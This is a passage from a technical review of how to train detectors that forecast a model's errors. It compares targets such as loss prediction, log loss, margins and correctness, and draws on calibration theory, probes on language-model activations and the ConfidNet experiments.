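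Yoo and Kweon first trained the module with squared error. This failed because losses shrink as the main network learns, and the module tracked that decline instead of learning which images were hard. They then trained it on pairs of images, penalizing it whenever its score for the image with the larger loss was not higher by at least a fixed amount. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the module ranked 90.7% of pairs correctly. It ranked about 70% correctly for object detection and 75% for human pose estimation, which locates the parts of a body in a picture. The failure of squared error here is weak evidence against using it to train a detector for a finished language model, whose losses no longer shrink.

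For classification, the module barely beat a much simpler method, which chose images by the entropy of the network's class probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Final accuracy was 91.01% with predicted loss, 90.59% with entropy and 87.64% with random choice. Loss prediction had a larger advantage in pose estimation, where the network provided no good estimate of its own uncertainty. The network outputs heatmaps, so Yoo and Kweon had to improvise an entropy. Its correlation with the actual loss was 0.45, against 0.68 for the predicted loss.

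Yoo and Kweon's module learned from the same images as the main network. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) objected in *DEUP* that a model's losses are too low on examples it has trained on, so a module fitted to those losses will underestimate the loss on new examples. Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, fits the loss predictor to examples that the main model has not trained on. Similarly, if a benchmark's answers appeared in a language model's pre-training text, a detector fitted to that benchmark may underestimate the model's loss on new questions.

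Lahlou and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar images. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual losses, compared with 0.381 for an ensemble (several networks trained separately). The two methods tied at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.933. The loss predictor also received estimates of how unusual each image was and how much the model's predictions varied. Lahlou and colleagues found such extra inputs critical, so the results can't be attributed to the choice of target alone.

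Later image work trained the loss predictor more simply. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) trains it together with the classifier, using the squared error between the predicted and actual log loss.

Training the loss predictor and the main network together can create a conflict between forecasting the loss and classifying images, as *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) points out. The remedy described in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (2025) is to stop the loss predictor's training signal from reaching the main network. A probe on a fixed language model doesn't need this step, because the model isn't being trained. The Earth-observation work also replaces squared error with a ranking penalty, so that scores stay comparable across tasks whose losses have different scales. The scores then no longer have a unit, so an operator must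 recalibrate them before reading them as losses or error rates.

### The model's own estimate of its loss

Yoo and Kweon's loss predictor did only slightly better than entropy in their classification test. Gollakota and colleagues show when a loss predictor can beat the model's own probabilities on questions with two possible outcomes.

Take a question with options A and B. Let p be the probability that the model gives to A, and let y be 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is. If the model's probabilities were right, A would be correct a fraction p of the time, and the expected log loss would be

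H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is the self-estimate of loss, which Gollakota and colleagues call the self-entropy predictor. It requires no training or activations. For p = 0.9, it is 0.325.

The self-estimate can be very good on average. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) show that a fully calibrated model's mean log loss equals the mean entropy of its predictions. When they recalibrated 45 open-weight language models on ordinary text, log loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34%, which suggests that the models were already close to calibrated. A detector is therefore useful only if it can predict on which individual questions the log loss departs from the self-estimate.

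A formula that holds for every proper scoring rule shows where such departures come from. For a forecast v and an outcome y,

loss(y, v) = H(v) + (y − v)H′(v)

where H′(v) is the slope of H at v, which also equals loss(1, v) − loss(0, v). For log loss the slope is ln((1 − v)/v), or −2.197 at v = 0.9. If A is correct, the formula gives 0.325 + 0.1 × (−2.197) = 0.105, which is −ln 0.9. If B is correct, it gives 0.325 + (−0.9) × (−2.197) = 2.303, which is −ln 0.1.

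Setting v to the model's probability p and subtracting the self-estimate leaves

loss − H(p) = (y − p)H′(p)

At run time, p and H′(p) are known, and only y is unknown. A loss predictor can therefore improve on the self-estimate only by predicting y − p, which means detecting when the model's probability is too high or too low.

### When a detector can beat the self-estimate

What a loss predictor can learn depends on what it reads, and Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A prediction-only predictor reads only p, while an input-aware predictor also reads the features of the question. A representation-aware predictor reads p, those features and a representation of the question, such as the model's hidden activations or vectors from a different model. Probes on hidden activations are representation-aware. A powerful enough computer could work out everything in the activations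 from the question and the model, but reading them spares a small detector that computation. Outside sources can add new facts, such as the patient's medical history when a hospital uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere.

Each level of access tests the model's probabilities in a different way. A predictor that sees just p can beat the self-estimate only if the model is miscalibrated overall. A predictor that sees more than p can exploit failures of multicalibration, or calibration within many, possibly overlapping, subgroups.

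Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.9 on 1,000 questions, and A is correct on 900 of them, so the model is calibrated. Half the questions are about history, where A is correct 98% of the time, and half are about drug doses, where A is correct 82% of the time. The model's self-estimate of log loss is 0.325 for every question, but its actual average log loss is 0.149 on history and 0.501 on drug doses. A detector can predict these values if the activations it reads distinguish the two subjects.

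Gollakota and colleagues measure a predictor's advantage as the mean squared error of the self-estimate minus that of the predictor. In the example, each forecast differs from the self-estimate by 0.176, and the advantage is the square of that, 0.031. Their main theorem places the multicalibration error between two functions of the advantage:

½ × (best advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage in F′)

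Here F is a family of loss predictors, such as all linear probes, and F′ also includes mixtures of those predictors with the self-estimate. The multicalibration error is the largest average of (y − p) × c, in absolute value, over a set of weights c. Each predictor f in F gives one weight, c = (f − H(p))H′(p).

The left-hand inequality takes two steps to prove. Let δ be the difference between the detector's forecast and the self-estimate. Expanding the squares gives

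advantage = 2E[δ(loss − H(p))] − E[δ²]

The last term can only lower the advantage, so dropping it leaves an upper bound. Replacing loss − H(p) with (y − p)H′(p) then gives

advantage ≤ 2E[δH′(p)(y − p)]

If the advantage is positive, the weighted average on the right must be positive too, so the model's probabilities are systematically wrong and the detector shows where. For the right-hand inequality, Gollakota and colleagues start from a miscalibration of size β and move the self-estimate by β times the matching δ. This produces a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β².

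A detector that clearly beats the self-estimate can therefore also be used to improve the model's probabilities. In the example, a developer could lower p to 0.82 on drug questions and raise it to 0.98 on history, and the self-estimate would then be accurate without the detector. If a model's probabilities were already right within every group that a linear probe can pick out, no linear probe could beat its self-estimate.

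A detector can probably add more to deployed language models than the figures for raw text suggest. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why ordinary pre-training favours calibration. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would lower its log loss, and training should make such a simple improvement. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. Models that had only been pre-trained were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was no longer true when models used chain-of-thought reasoning or had been further trained to follow instructions, as most deployed systems have been.

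### Tests of the theory

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two tabular datasets, one about credit-card defaults and the other about a bank's marketing calls. They divided the customers into 13 subgroups in the first and 15 in the second, using features such as occupation and education. They trained six kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests and a small neural network, and then fitted four kinds of loss predictor to each. They measured multicalibration error as the worst calibration error in any subgroup.

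The loss predictors' advantage grew with that error for every kind of loss predictor they tested. They then used only a neural network as the loss predictor and compared subgroups. For the decision tree, support vector machine and naive Bayes, which were poorly calibrated, the advantage was greatest in the worst-calibrated subgroups. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated, it was negligible in every subgroup. These experiments support the theorem, but the target was squared loss and the loss predictors were input-aware, so they did not test log loss, hidden activations or language models.

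*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) comes closer to a probe. It trained a small network to predict whether an image classifier was wrong, using the 512 activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer and a held-out fifth of the training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the detector's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew substantially as the classifier trained, even after the experimenters rescaled that confidence to improve overall calibration. This fits the theory, since one adjustment for all images may not correct errors within groups. On the easier CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly changed. However, the experiment tracked only changes since the first round of training, so the advantage itself may not have been near zero.

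### Turning a loss forecast into a probability

With two options, the same formula converts a loss forecast into a probability. Let q be the true chance that A is correct, given everything the detector can see. Averaging the formula over outcomes replaces y with q, so the expected loss is

L = H(p) + (q − p)H′(p)

and solving for q gives

q = p + (L − H(p)) / H′(p)

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and the detector forecasts a log loss of 0.5. Then

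q = 0.9 + (0.5 − 0.325) / (−2.197) = 0.82

The forecast is higher than the self-estimate, so the model is overconfident, and the greedy answer has an 18% chance of being wrong instead of 10%.

The conversion fails at p = 0.5, where H′(p) is zero and the formula divides by zero. The log loss there is 0.693 whichever option is correct, so the target contains no information about which option is right, and more training data cannot help. Close to 0.5, the formula works in principle but magnifies any error in the forecast.

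| Model's probability for A | Self-estimate H(p) | Slope H′(p) | Error in q if L is off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.55 | 0.688 | −0.201 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | −0.847 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | −2.197 | 0.02 |

This drawback matters because the model's probabilities are least informative about which option is right when they are nearly tied. If the activations show that A is correct in 80% of such cases, a detector trained on grades can learn this, while one trained on log loss gets almost the same label whether A is right or wrong. Gollakota and colleagues suggest combining several proper losses with different blind spots. The Brier score would not help here, since its slope, 1 − 2p, is also zero at 0.5.

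With more than two options, a forecast of log loss doesn't determine how likely the model's top choice is to be correct. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the detector forecasts a log loss of 0.9. The first option would have to be correct 44% of the time to produce that average loss if the third is never correct, but 78% of the time if the second is never correct. An operator who needs an error rate would therefore have to recalibrate the forecasts against graded answers, even though predicting log loss seemed to make grading unnecessary.

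### Rare, very large losses

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate a fit by squared error. Suppose 100 questions have activations that the detector can't tell apart. The log loss is 0.05 on 99 of them and 12 on the other, where the model gave the correct answer a probability of about six in a million. The average is 0.17, more than three times the typical value, and that one question accounts for 99% of the squared error around the average. The average is the right forecast of expected log loss, but a detector trained without that question would predict 0.05.

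One remedy is to clip the losses. With a ceiling of 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01, the average in the example falls to about 0.10 and becomes more stable. Clipping also bounds the loss, as Gollakota and colleagues' theorem assumes, though they note that limits on the model's probabilities can extend the theorem to log loss. The detector then forecasts the clipped loss, so it no longer distinguishes a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.00001.

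Another option is to change the detector's training loss. *Loss Prediction* (2021), which forecasts a speech recogniser's losses, reports that gradients exploded and training failed when it combined the recogniser's losses with the forecasting error. It switched to a penalty that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. This penalty pulls forecasts away from the mean and towards the median, so it gives less weight to rare confident errors, even though they were a main reason for choosing log loss.

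A cleaner solution is to predict exp(−log loss), the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. This probability always lies between 0 and 1, and the image-classification method ConfidNet uses it as its target. If each answer has only one wording, it equals the success rate that soft labels estimate, but has no sampling noise.

The designer has to make this change before fitting the detector. In the earlier example of three questions with log losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the correct answers had probabilities of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.05, which average 0.59. A detector that forecasts the average log loss of 1.1 would give exp(−1.1) = 0.33, far below the true success rate. Predicting the probability directly avoids this mistake, but the detector then forecasts correctness under random sampling and no longer gives confident errors the distinctive treatment they get under log loss.

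### Unavoidable uncertainty

Log loss can be high because the model lacks knowledge or because the outcome is unpredictable. Lahlou and colleagues express this as

expected log loss = entropy of the true answer distribution + KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has an expected log loss of 0.693, all of it unavoidable. A model that gives the same 50% to a historical fact has the same loss, but all of it comes from ignorance.

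This objection has little force for questions with one settled answer, where the unavoidable part of the loss is zero. It also applies to correctness, since a prediction of a fair coin flip is wrong half the time however much the model knows. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer may not care why it could be wrong, though the cause matters more when deciding whether a stronger model would do better.

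The objection is stronger for ordinary text. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is essentially one correct continuation, but after "Vänern is" there are many. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to many possible continuations, using a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. When a small model's next-token prediction was uncertain and the large model's was confident, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to lack of knowledge. Linear probes on the small model's activations identified these cases with an AUROC above 0.9, and probes trained on Wikipedia stayed above 0.8 on other material, such as code. Ahdritz and colleagues made the main task easier by leaving out cases in which the large model's prediction was neither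 nearly certain nor about as uncertain as the small model's.

Predicting the size of the avoidable loss was much harder. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of stronger reference models and those of the models under test. They trained linear probes to predict this divergence, using squared error, and scored them by R², the share of the variation that a forecast explains. The scores below are for the largest models they tested in four families.

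| Model family | Linear probe on activations | Entropy of one model's predictions | Disagreement among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.100 | 0.265 | 0.351 |
| DataDecide | −0.083 | 0.127 | 0.273 |
| Qwen | −1.349 | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Delphi | −1.591 | 0.116 | 0.347 |

A negative R² means that a constant forecast would have done better. The probes did worse than entropy in every family, although they read activations that the model had used to compute the predictions from which entropy is calculated. They had only 1,152 training positions to fit thousands of weights, while the entropy forecast had two numbers to fit, so more data or a different fitting procedure might change the result. R² also penalises errors of scale, so a probe with a bad score may still rank cases usefully. The result is still direct evidence about linear probes for a loss-based target in language models, and it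 counts against assuming that a continuous label makes learning easy.

### Dependence on the reference wording

Log loss on free text depends on how the reference answer is worded, as the Canberra example showed. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which a person wants to be submerged in water and has to choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't one of the options, and leave little for "whirlpool bath". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

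The distortion can be large. Holtzman and colleagues corrected for it by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a generic prompt, to offset the lower probability of rare wordings. This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. The corrected score is also no longer the log loss of anything the model would write.

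A detector trained on uncorrected log losses will partly learn which questions have answers that can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30, two full-sentence versions of the same answer 0.35 and 0.25, and "Sydney" 0.10. The log loss of the reference answer "Canberra" is 1.20, although 90% of the model's answers would be right.

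The natural reply is to add up the probabilities of all equivalent answers before taking the logarithm, which gives −ln 0.90 = 0.105. Nakkiran and colleagues define the probability of a meaning as the total over every string that expresses it. For multiple-choice questions, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the problem as the probability that synonyms take from the listed options. It also gives a simple check. If the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, synonyms can't change which option wins. They can still change the log loss. A correct option with a probability of 0.50 has a log loss of 0.69, but if synonyms hold another 0.15, the log loss for the meaning as a whole is 0.43.

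For open questions, nobody can list every correct string, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the totals by sampling answers and using another language model to group those with the same meaning. Computing log loss this way requires the sampling and grading that log loss was supposed to avoid, and the logarithm amplifies the sampling noise. If the correct meaning has a probability of 0.1, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time, and the estimated log loss will then be infinite unless it is clipped. The share of correct samples, used directly as a soft label, is always finite.

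## The case for predicting the margin

With more than two options, a model can have a log loss of 0.8 whether its answer is right or wrong. The sign of the margin shows whether the answer was right, and its size shows how far the model was from the opposite result.

The size of the margin is most useful when errors are rare. Suppose the margins of a group of similar questions follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so that 2.3% of the greedy answers are wrong. A designer who grades 50 of them will find no errors 32% of the time, and the error rate estimated from the hard labels will then be zero. The average of the 50 margins will usually fall between 1.7 and 2.3, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 1% to 4%. Right answers contribute to this estimate because some of them were only narrowly right. The calculation assumes the designer knows the shape of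 the curve, though, and real margins may include more confident errors than a bell curve allows.

*The Gentle Collapse* (2026) describes a similar effect in networks that learn one task after another and forget the earlier ones. Accuracy on an old class often dropped abruptly to zero and then gave no further information, while continuous measures declined gradually.

The margin also shows how far a model's scores can shift without changing whether its answer is right. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, for example, shifts its scores slightly. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026) proves that if no candidate's score moves by more than e, the margin moves by at most 2e. If e is 0.1, every answer with a margin above 0.2 stays right and every answer with a margin below −0.2 stays wrong. Only the answers in between need grading again, and hard labels don't identify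 them.

### Two quantities called the margin

"Margin" has two meanings in this field. One is the difference in log-probability between the model's two most probable answers, regardless of whether either is correct. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can compute this gap at run time, so it can serve as an input to a detector, but there is no reason to train a detector to predict it. The other, defined earlier, is the correct answer's lead over the most probable wrong answer. Computing it requires the answer key, so it can serve as a target.

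*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) points out that an answer with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 has the same entropy whether it is right or wrong. The top-two gap is also the same in both cases, at 0.62, but the margin is +0.62 when the answer is right and −0.62 when it is wrong. In general, the margin equals the top-two gap g when the model is right and is −g or lower when it is wrong.

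### The top-two gap as a confidence score

In selective classification, a model answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) trace one such score, the gap between the top two answers' scores, to a 1989 handwriting-recognition system. They also explain an advantage it has over the more common confidence score, the probability of the top answer.

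*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives an example with two images. The model assigns three classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for the first image, and 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22 for the second. The first image has the higher top probability, but the second has the larger gap between its top two raw scores, 0.87 against 0.43. Doubling all the raw scores changes none of the model's answers, but the top probabilities become 0.70 and 0.75, which reverses their order. The gaps also double, so their order stays the same. Liang and colleagues prove that as the scale of the scores grows, the ranking by top probability approaches the ranking by gap.

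A stable ranking can still be wrong. If the original probabilities are true, the first image is the safer one to accept, because its answer has a 60% chance of being right and the other has 55%. In that case the top probability is the best possible score, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) explains. In *Know When to Abstain* (2025), Heng and Soh prove that the gap is equally good if the model is calibrated and nearly all the probability lies on two classes. Real classifiers are often miscalibrated, and in Heng and Soh's experiments the gap generally did better than the top probability.

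The gap can also be informative when the score itself varies for irrelevant reasons. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes by how well they fit a patient's symptoms. Its first suggestion was right in 13.3% of 939 cases of ultra-rare disease, and in 29.0% of the tenth of cases with the largest gap (interval 17.7% to 42.7%). The top score couldn't be used to identify cases where the first suggestion was more likely to be right, because too many cases tied.

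Subtracting one candidate's score from another's cancels whatever the two have in common. That helps if the common part is noise, but the common part may also be the evidence that any candidate fits. When Jiang and colleagues ranked scientific abstracts by relevance to a claim, the gap between scores was better than the top score at showing whether the top-ranked abstract was relevant (an AUROC of 0.836 against 0.764). But when they removed some relevant abstracts, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that no relevant abstract was left. An operator whose multiple-choice questions may have no correct option would face the same problem.

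A large gap can also have the wrong cause. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three image classifiers on birds pasted onto land or water. With a threshold on the gap meant to accept 80% of images, the acceptance rate for the least accepted combination of bird and background was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Using the top raw score instead reduced the shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the error rate among accepted images by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

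These results support giving a detector the top-two gap as an input, but they are not evidence about whether to train it to predict the margin, because none of these scores depends on which answer is correct.

### How the margin relates to log loss

With two options, the correct one has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), so the margin determines the log loss:

L = ln(1 + e^(−m))

A margin of +2 gives a log loss of 0.127, a margin of 0 gives 0.693 and a margin of −2 gives 2.127. The two measures therefore rank any two questions the same way. But a detector predicts averages over questions it can't tell apart, and averages can disagree. Suppose there are two such groups, each with two questions:

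| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | +1, +1 | +6, −2 |
| Average margin | +1 | +2 |
| Average log loss | 0.313 | 1.065 |
| Share of answers wrong | 0% | 50% |

Group B has a better average margin but does worse on the other two measures. Raising a margin from +1 to +6 reduces the log loss by only 0.31, because the log loss is already low at +1.

With more options, the exact link disappears even for a single question. Let d_j be the log-probability of the correct option minus that of wrong option j. Then

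L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−d_j))

where the sum runs over all the wrong options. Log loss depends on every d_j, whereas the margin is just the smallest of them. For K options and a given margin, the log loss can lie anywhere between ln(1 + e^(−m)) and ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)). At a margin of 0, that range is 0.693 to 1.386 for four options, and 0.693 to 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

A designer could restore the link by comparing the correct option with all the other options combined, using ln(p(c) / (1 − p(c))). The result would then be positive only when the correct option has more than half the probability. For Q1, where the correct option has the highest probability at 0.40, the result would be −0.41 even though the greedy answer is right.

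### The margin cut off at zero

Corbière and colleagues, who developed ConfidNet, also defined a target that keeps half of the margin. It is the probability of the true class divided by the probability of the top class. If the model is right, these are the same class and the ratio is 1. If the model is wrong, the top class is the strongest rival, so the logarithm of the ratio is ln p(c) − ln p(r), which is the margin. Both cases fit in one formula:

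ln(p(true class) / p(top class)) = min(m, 0)

For Q1 the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. For Q2 the ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 and its logarithm is −0.105.

This target distinguishes large errors from narrow ones, but it gives every right answer the same label, however small the margin. If a model is right 97% of the time, 97% of the labels are identical. Corbière and colleagues warn that this may make the ratio harder to learn, and the ratio beat the plain true-class probability on only one of the two image datasets they report. It does, however, prevent very large positive margins from influencing the fit.

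### Evidence from inside models

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tracked the margin through the layers of three models that answer questions about images. At each layer, they converted the activations into scores the same way the model does after its last layer, which gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped there. They call the correct answer's lead in these scores the truth margin.

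The test questions were about whether an object appears in a picture. In LLaVA-1.5, the correct answer's margin over the alternatives stayed small through the first half of its 32 layers. The margin began to grow around layer 21 and averaged 9.20 at the end. In PaliGemma, it peaked at 10.85 in layer 14 of 18 and then shrank somewhat.

Mann and colleagues also trained detectors on the activations to predict whether each answer was right. The AUROC scores were as follows.

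| Model | Output confidence | Truth margin | Correctness detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.541 | 0.722 | 0.956 |
| PaliGemma | 0.554 | 0.701 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.532 | 0.634 | 0.971 |

This table doesn't show that correctness is the better target, because no detector in the experiment learned to predict the truth margin. Mann and colleagues computed the margin with the answer key, so it couldn't be used on a new question. The margin's scores are also oddly low. At the last layer, a positive margin should mean that the greedy answer is right, which would give an AUROC of 1. The scores could fall short if the margins came from earlier layers, or if the grader accepted a form of "yes" that the margin counted as a rival answer.

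The case for predicting the margin rests mostly on theory, because very little published work trains a detector to predict a language model's margin from its activations. The nearest example is an informal experiment, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, which fitted a linear map from the activations of Llama-3.2-1B to the raw score of the correct next token. A margin would also subtract the score of the rival token. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried several targets, including how hard people find a question, but not the margin.

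One theoretical argument is weaker than it looks. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that, for two fixed answers A and B, the difference between their raw scores is an exact linear function of the final activations h:

z(A) − z(B) = (u_A − u_B)·h + (b_A − b_B)

Here u and b are the weights and offsets that the model's output layer uses for each answer. On yes-or-no questions, a linear detector could perfectly reproduce the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no", but the model's output already gives that difference. The margin equals this difference when "yes" is correct and has the opposite sign when "no" is correct, so the detector would still have to predict which answer is correct.

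### What a forecast margin says about the error rate

With two options, those two parts separate neatly. Let q be the chance that the greedy answer is right. The margin is g with probability q and −g otherwise, so

E[m] = qg − (1 − q)g = (2q − 1)g

and therefore

q = ½(1 + E[m] / g)

For a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.9, g is 2.197. A forecast margin of 1.41 then gives q = 0.82, the same value that a forecast log loss of 0.5 gave for this model. The two agree because, for fixed model probabilities and two options, log loss equals a constant minus half the margin. A detector that also reads the probabilities can therefore learn the same thing from either target. At an exact tie, g is zero, so q can't be recovered from either the margin or log loss.

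This complicates the argument about near misses. If a detector fitted with squared error estimates q as q̂, its extra penalty is 4g²(q̂ − q)². The same error in q therefore adds 1,600 times as much penalty when g is 4 as when g is 0.1, so a detector trained on margins learns mainly about answers the model is confident in and very little about nearly tied ones. That may be acceptable, because an operator can see that the gap is small and send those answers for review, but it is a loss if the activations reveal which of two nearly tied answers is right.

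When a question has more than two options, a forecast margin must be recalibrated to give an error rate. Even then, that rate is only an average over all the questions with the same forecast. A detector that outputs only the mean margin can give the same forecast for groups of questions with different error rates. For example, if the margins in a group follow a bell curve with a mean of 1, the model is right 84% of the time when their standard deviation is 1, but only 60% of the time when it is 4.

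Changing the training loss is a better remedy. Absolute error trains the detector to predict the median margin, and a positive median means that at least half of the answers are right, which a positive mean does not guarantee. For a stricter standard, penalizing overestimates 19 times as heavily as underestimates of the same size trains the detector to predict the 5th percentile. If that percentile is positive, at least 95% of the answers are right. In the earlier table, it is +1 for Group A and −2 for Group B, so the detector would correctly rank Group A above Group B. But each standard needs its own detector or output, and estimating a low percentile reliably takes a lot of data.

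### Large margins and different scales

Margins can be very large in both directions, whereas log loss is large only when the model does badly. Answers with margins of 5 and 15 are both safely right, but the squared difference between them is 100, compared with 0.36 between a narrow success at +0.3 and a narrow failure at −0.3. A few very easy questions can therefore dominate a fit that uses squared error.

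A designer can limit this by clipping the margins or by squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1 with

t = 1 / (1 + e^(−km))

where k sets how sharply the target changes around zero. With k = 1, the targets for Q1 and Q2 are 0.53 and 0.47. With k = 20, they are 0.94 and 0.11. As k grows, the target approaches the hard label, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The margin and correctness are thus two ends of one scale, and a designer can choose k by testing several values on held-out questions. Most of the extra information in the margin survives only at moderate values of k.

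Another objection is that margins have different scales in different models. If one model's raw scores are three times another's, both give the same greedy answers, but the first has margins three times as large. An operator who ranks the answers of a single model can ignore this, but a router that compares models would first have to convert each model's forecasts into probabilities.

The choice of unit can matter even within one model. Jiang and colleagues studied a diagnostic tool that reports the same ranking as both likelihood ratios and probabilities. The gap between the top two scores was slightly better than the top score alone when they used likelihood ratios, but much worse when they used probabilities. Designers should therefore compute every margin from log-probabilities or raw scores.

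### Free text

The most serious practical obstacle to predicting the margin is that free text has no fixed list of competing answers. The token-by-token margin described earlier avoids this problem. If every token of the reference answer has a positive margin, greedy decoding will reproduce that answer word for word. The smallest token margin is therefore a natural margin for the whole answer, and unlike an average, it is always low when even one token is badly wrong.

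Margins are often negative when the vocabulary is large. A negative margin may only mean that the model prefers another wording. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) used the 10th percentile of the margins in a dataset as a robust substitute for the minimum, and in machine translation this percentile stayed negative throughout training.

Mann and colleagues computed the margin for only the first content token of the reference answer. If a question had several accepted answers, they took the largest margin. This handles short answers with known alternatives, but it fails when right and wrong answers start with the same token. If the correct answer is "New York" and the model is about to answer "New Delhi", the margin may still be large and positive.

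Sampling whole answers doesn't automatically produce a competing answer either. Jiang and colleagues note that the two highest-scoring samples are usually the same string. As with log loss, a designer would have to group the samples by meaning and then compare the correct group with the largest wrong one.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* takes a different route and compares two given answers directly. Its ranking detector scores answers A and B to the same question by

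s(A, B) = w·(h_A − h_B)

where h_A and h_B are the activations for each answer. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the order in which they appear can't affect the choice. This resembles a margin in form and needs no list of every possible rival. It suits a system that has written several answers and has to pick one, but if both answers are wrong, the score will still favour one of them.

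## Experiments that change only the training target

The case for each target depends partly on how well a detector can learn it from a limited number of questions, which can't be worked out algebraically. The direct test is to train the same detector several times, changing only the target, and compare the results. Few researchers have done this. The main experiments use image classifiers, models of tabular data and, in one case, language models, and each compares only some of the candidate targets.

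### How the test can favour one target

The way researchers score the detectors can affect which one does better. Suppose one detector predicts log loss perfectly and another predicts greedy correctness perfectly. They will rank Q1 and Q2, the two invented questions, in opposite orders. Researchers who test on greedy answers will mark the log-loss detector's order wrong, while those who test on sampled answers will mark the correctness detector's order wrong.

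If the detector is tested by AUROC on greedy errors, the best ranking orders questions by the probability that the greedy answer is wrong, given the activations. Suppose one group of questions has an error rate of 30% and another has 10%, and we draw one question from each. The probability that only the answer from the 30% group is wrong is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that only the other answer is wrong is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. AUROC counts only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, so ranking the 30% group as riskier is correct in 27 of every 34 pairs counted.

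A flexible detector trained on greedy correctness will learn this ranking if it has enough data, and no other target can then beat it on this test. When another target does win, the difference comes from training. The detector may have learned more from scarce data with that target's labels, or the training on correctness may have gone wrong. Either way, the advantage may disappear with more questions or a better training loss.

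### ConfidNet

The best-known experiment is ConfidNet, from 2019. Corbière and colleagues trained an image classifier, froze it, and attached a small five-layer network to its second-to-last layer. They trained this network with squared error to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, which equals exp(−log loss). They then fine-tuned a copy of the classifier's earlier layers for the detector, and left the original unchanged so that its answers stayed the same. This fine-tuning goes beyond an ordinary probe, but it added only one or two points to the results.

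The limits on log loss given earlier imply that a classifier with K classes is right whenever the true-class probability is above 1/2 and wrong whenever it is below 1/K. With ten classes, right and wrong answers can overlap only between 0.1 and 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the overlap was very small. Corbière and colleagues suggest that this is because modern networks are overconfident, which pushes the true-class probability towards 0 or 1.

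These guarantees hold for the true value but not for the detector's forecast of it. If the detector can't distinguish two images with true-class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.26, its best forecast for both is the average, 0.62. That forecast is above 1/2 even though the classifier gets the second image wrong.

Corbière and colleagues judged detectors mainly by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AUPR about equal to the classifier's error rate, which is 7.8% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. On that classifier, ConfidNet scored 49.9%, compared with 45.4% for the classifier's own top probability. The largest gain, from 37.7% to 57.4%, was for a small network that read handwritten digits.

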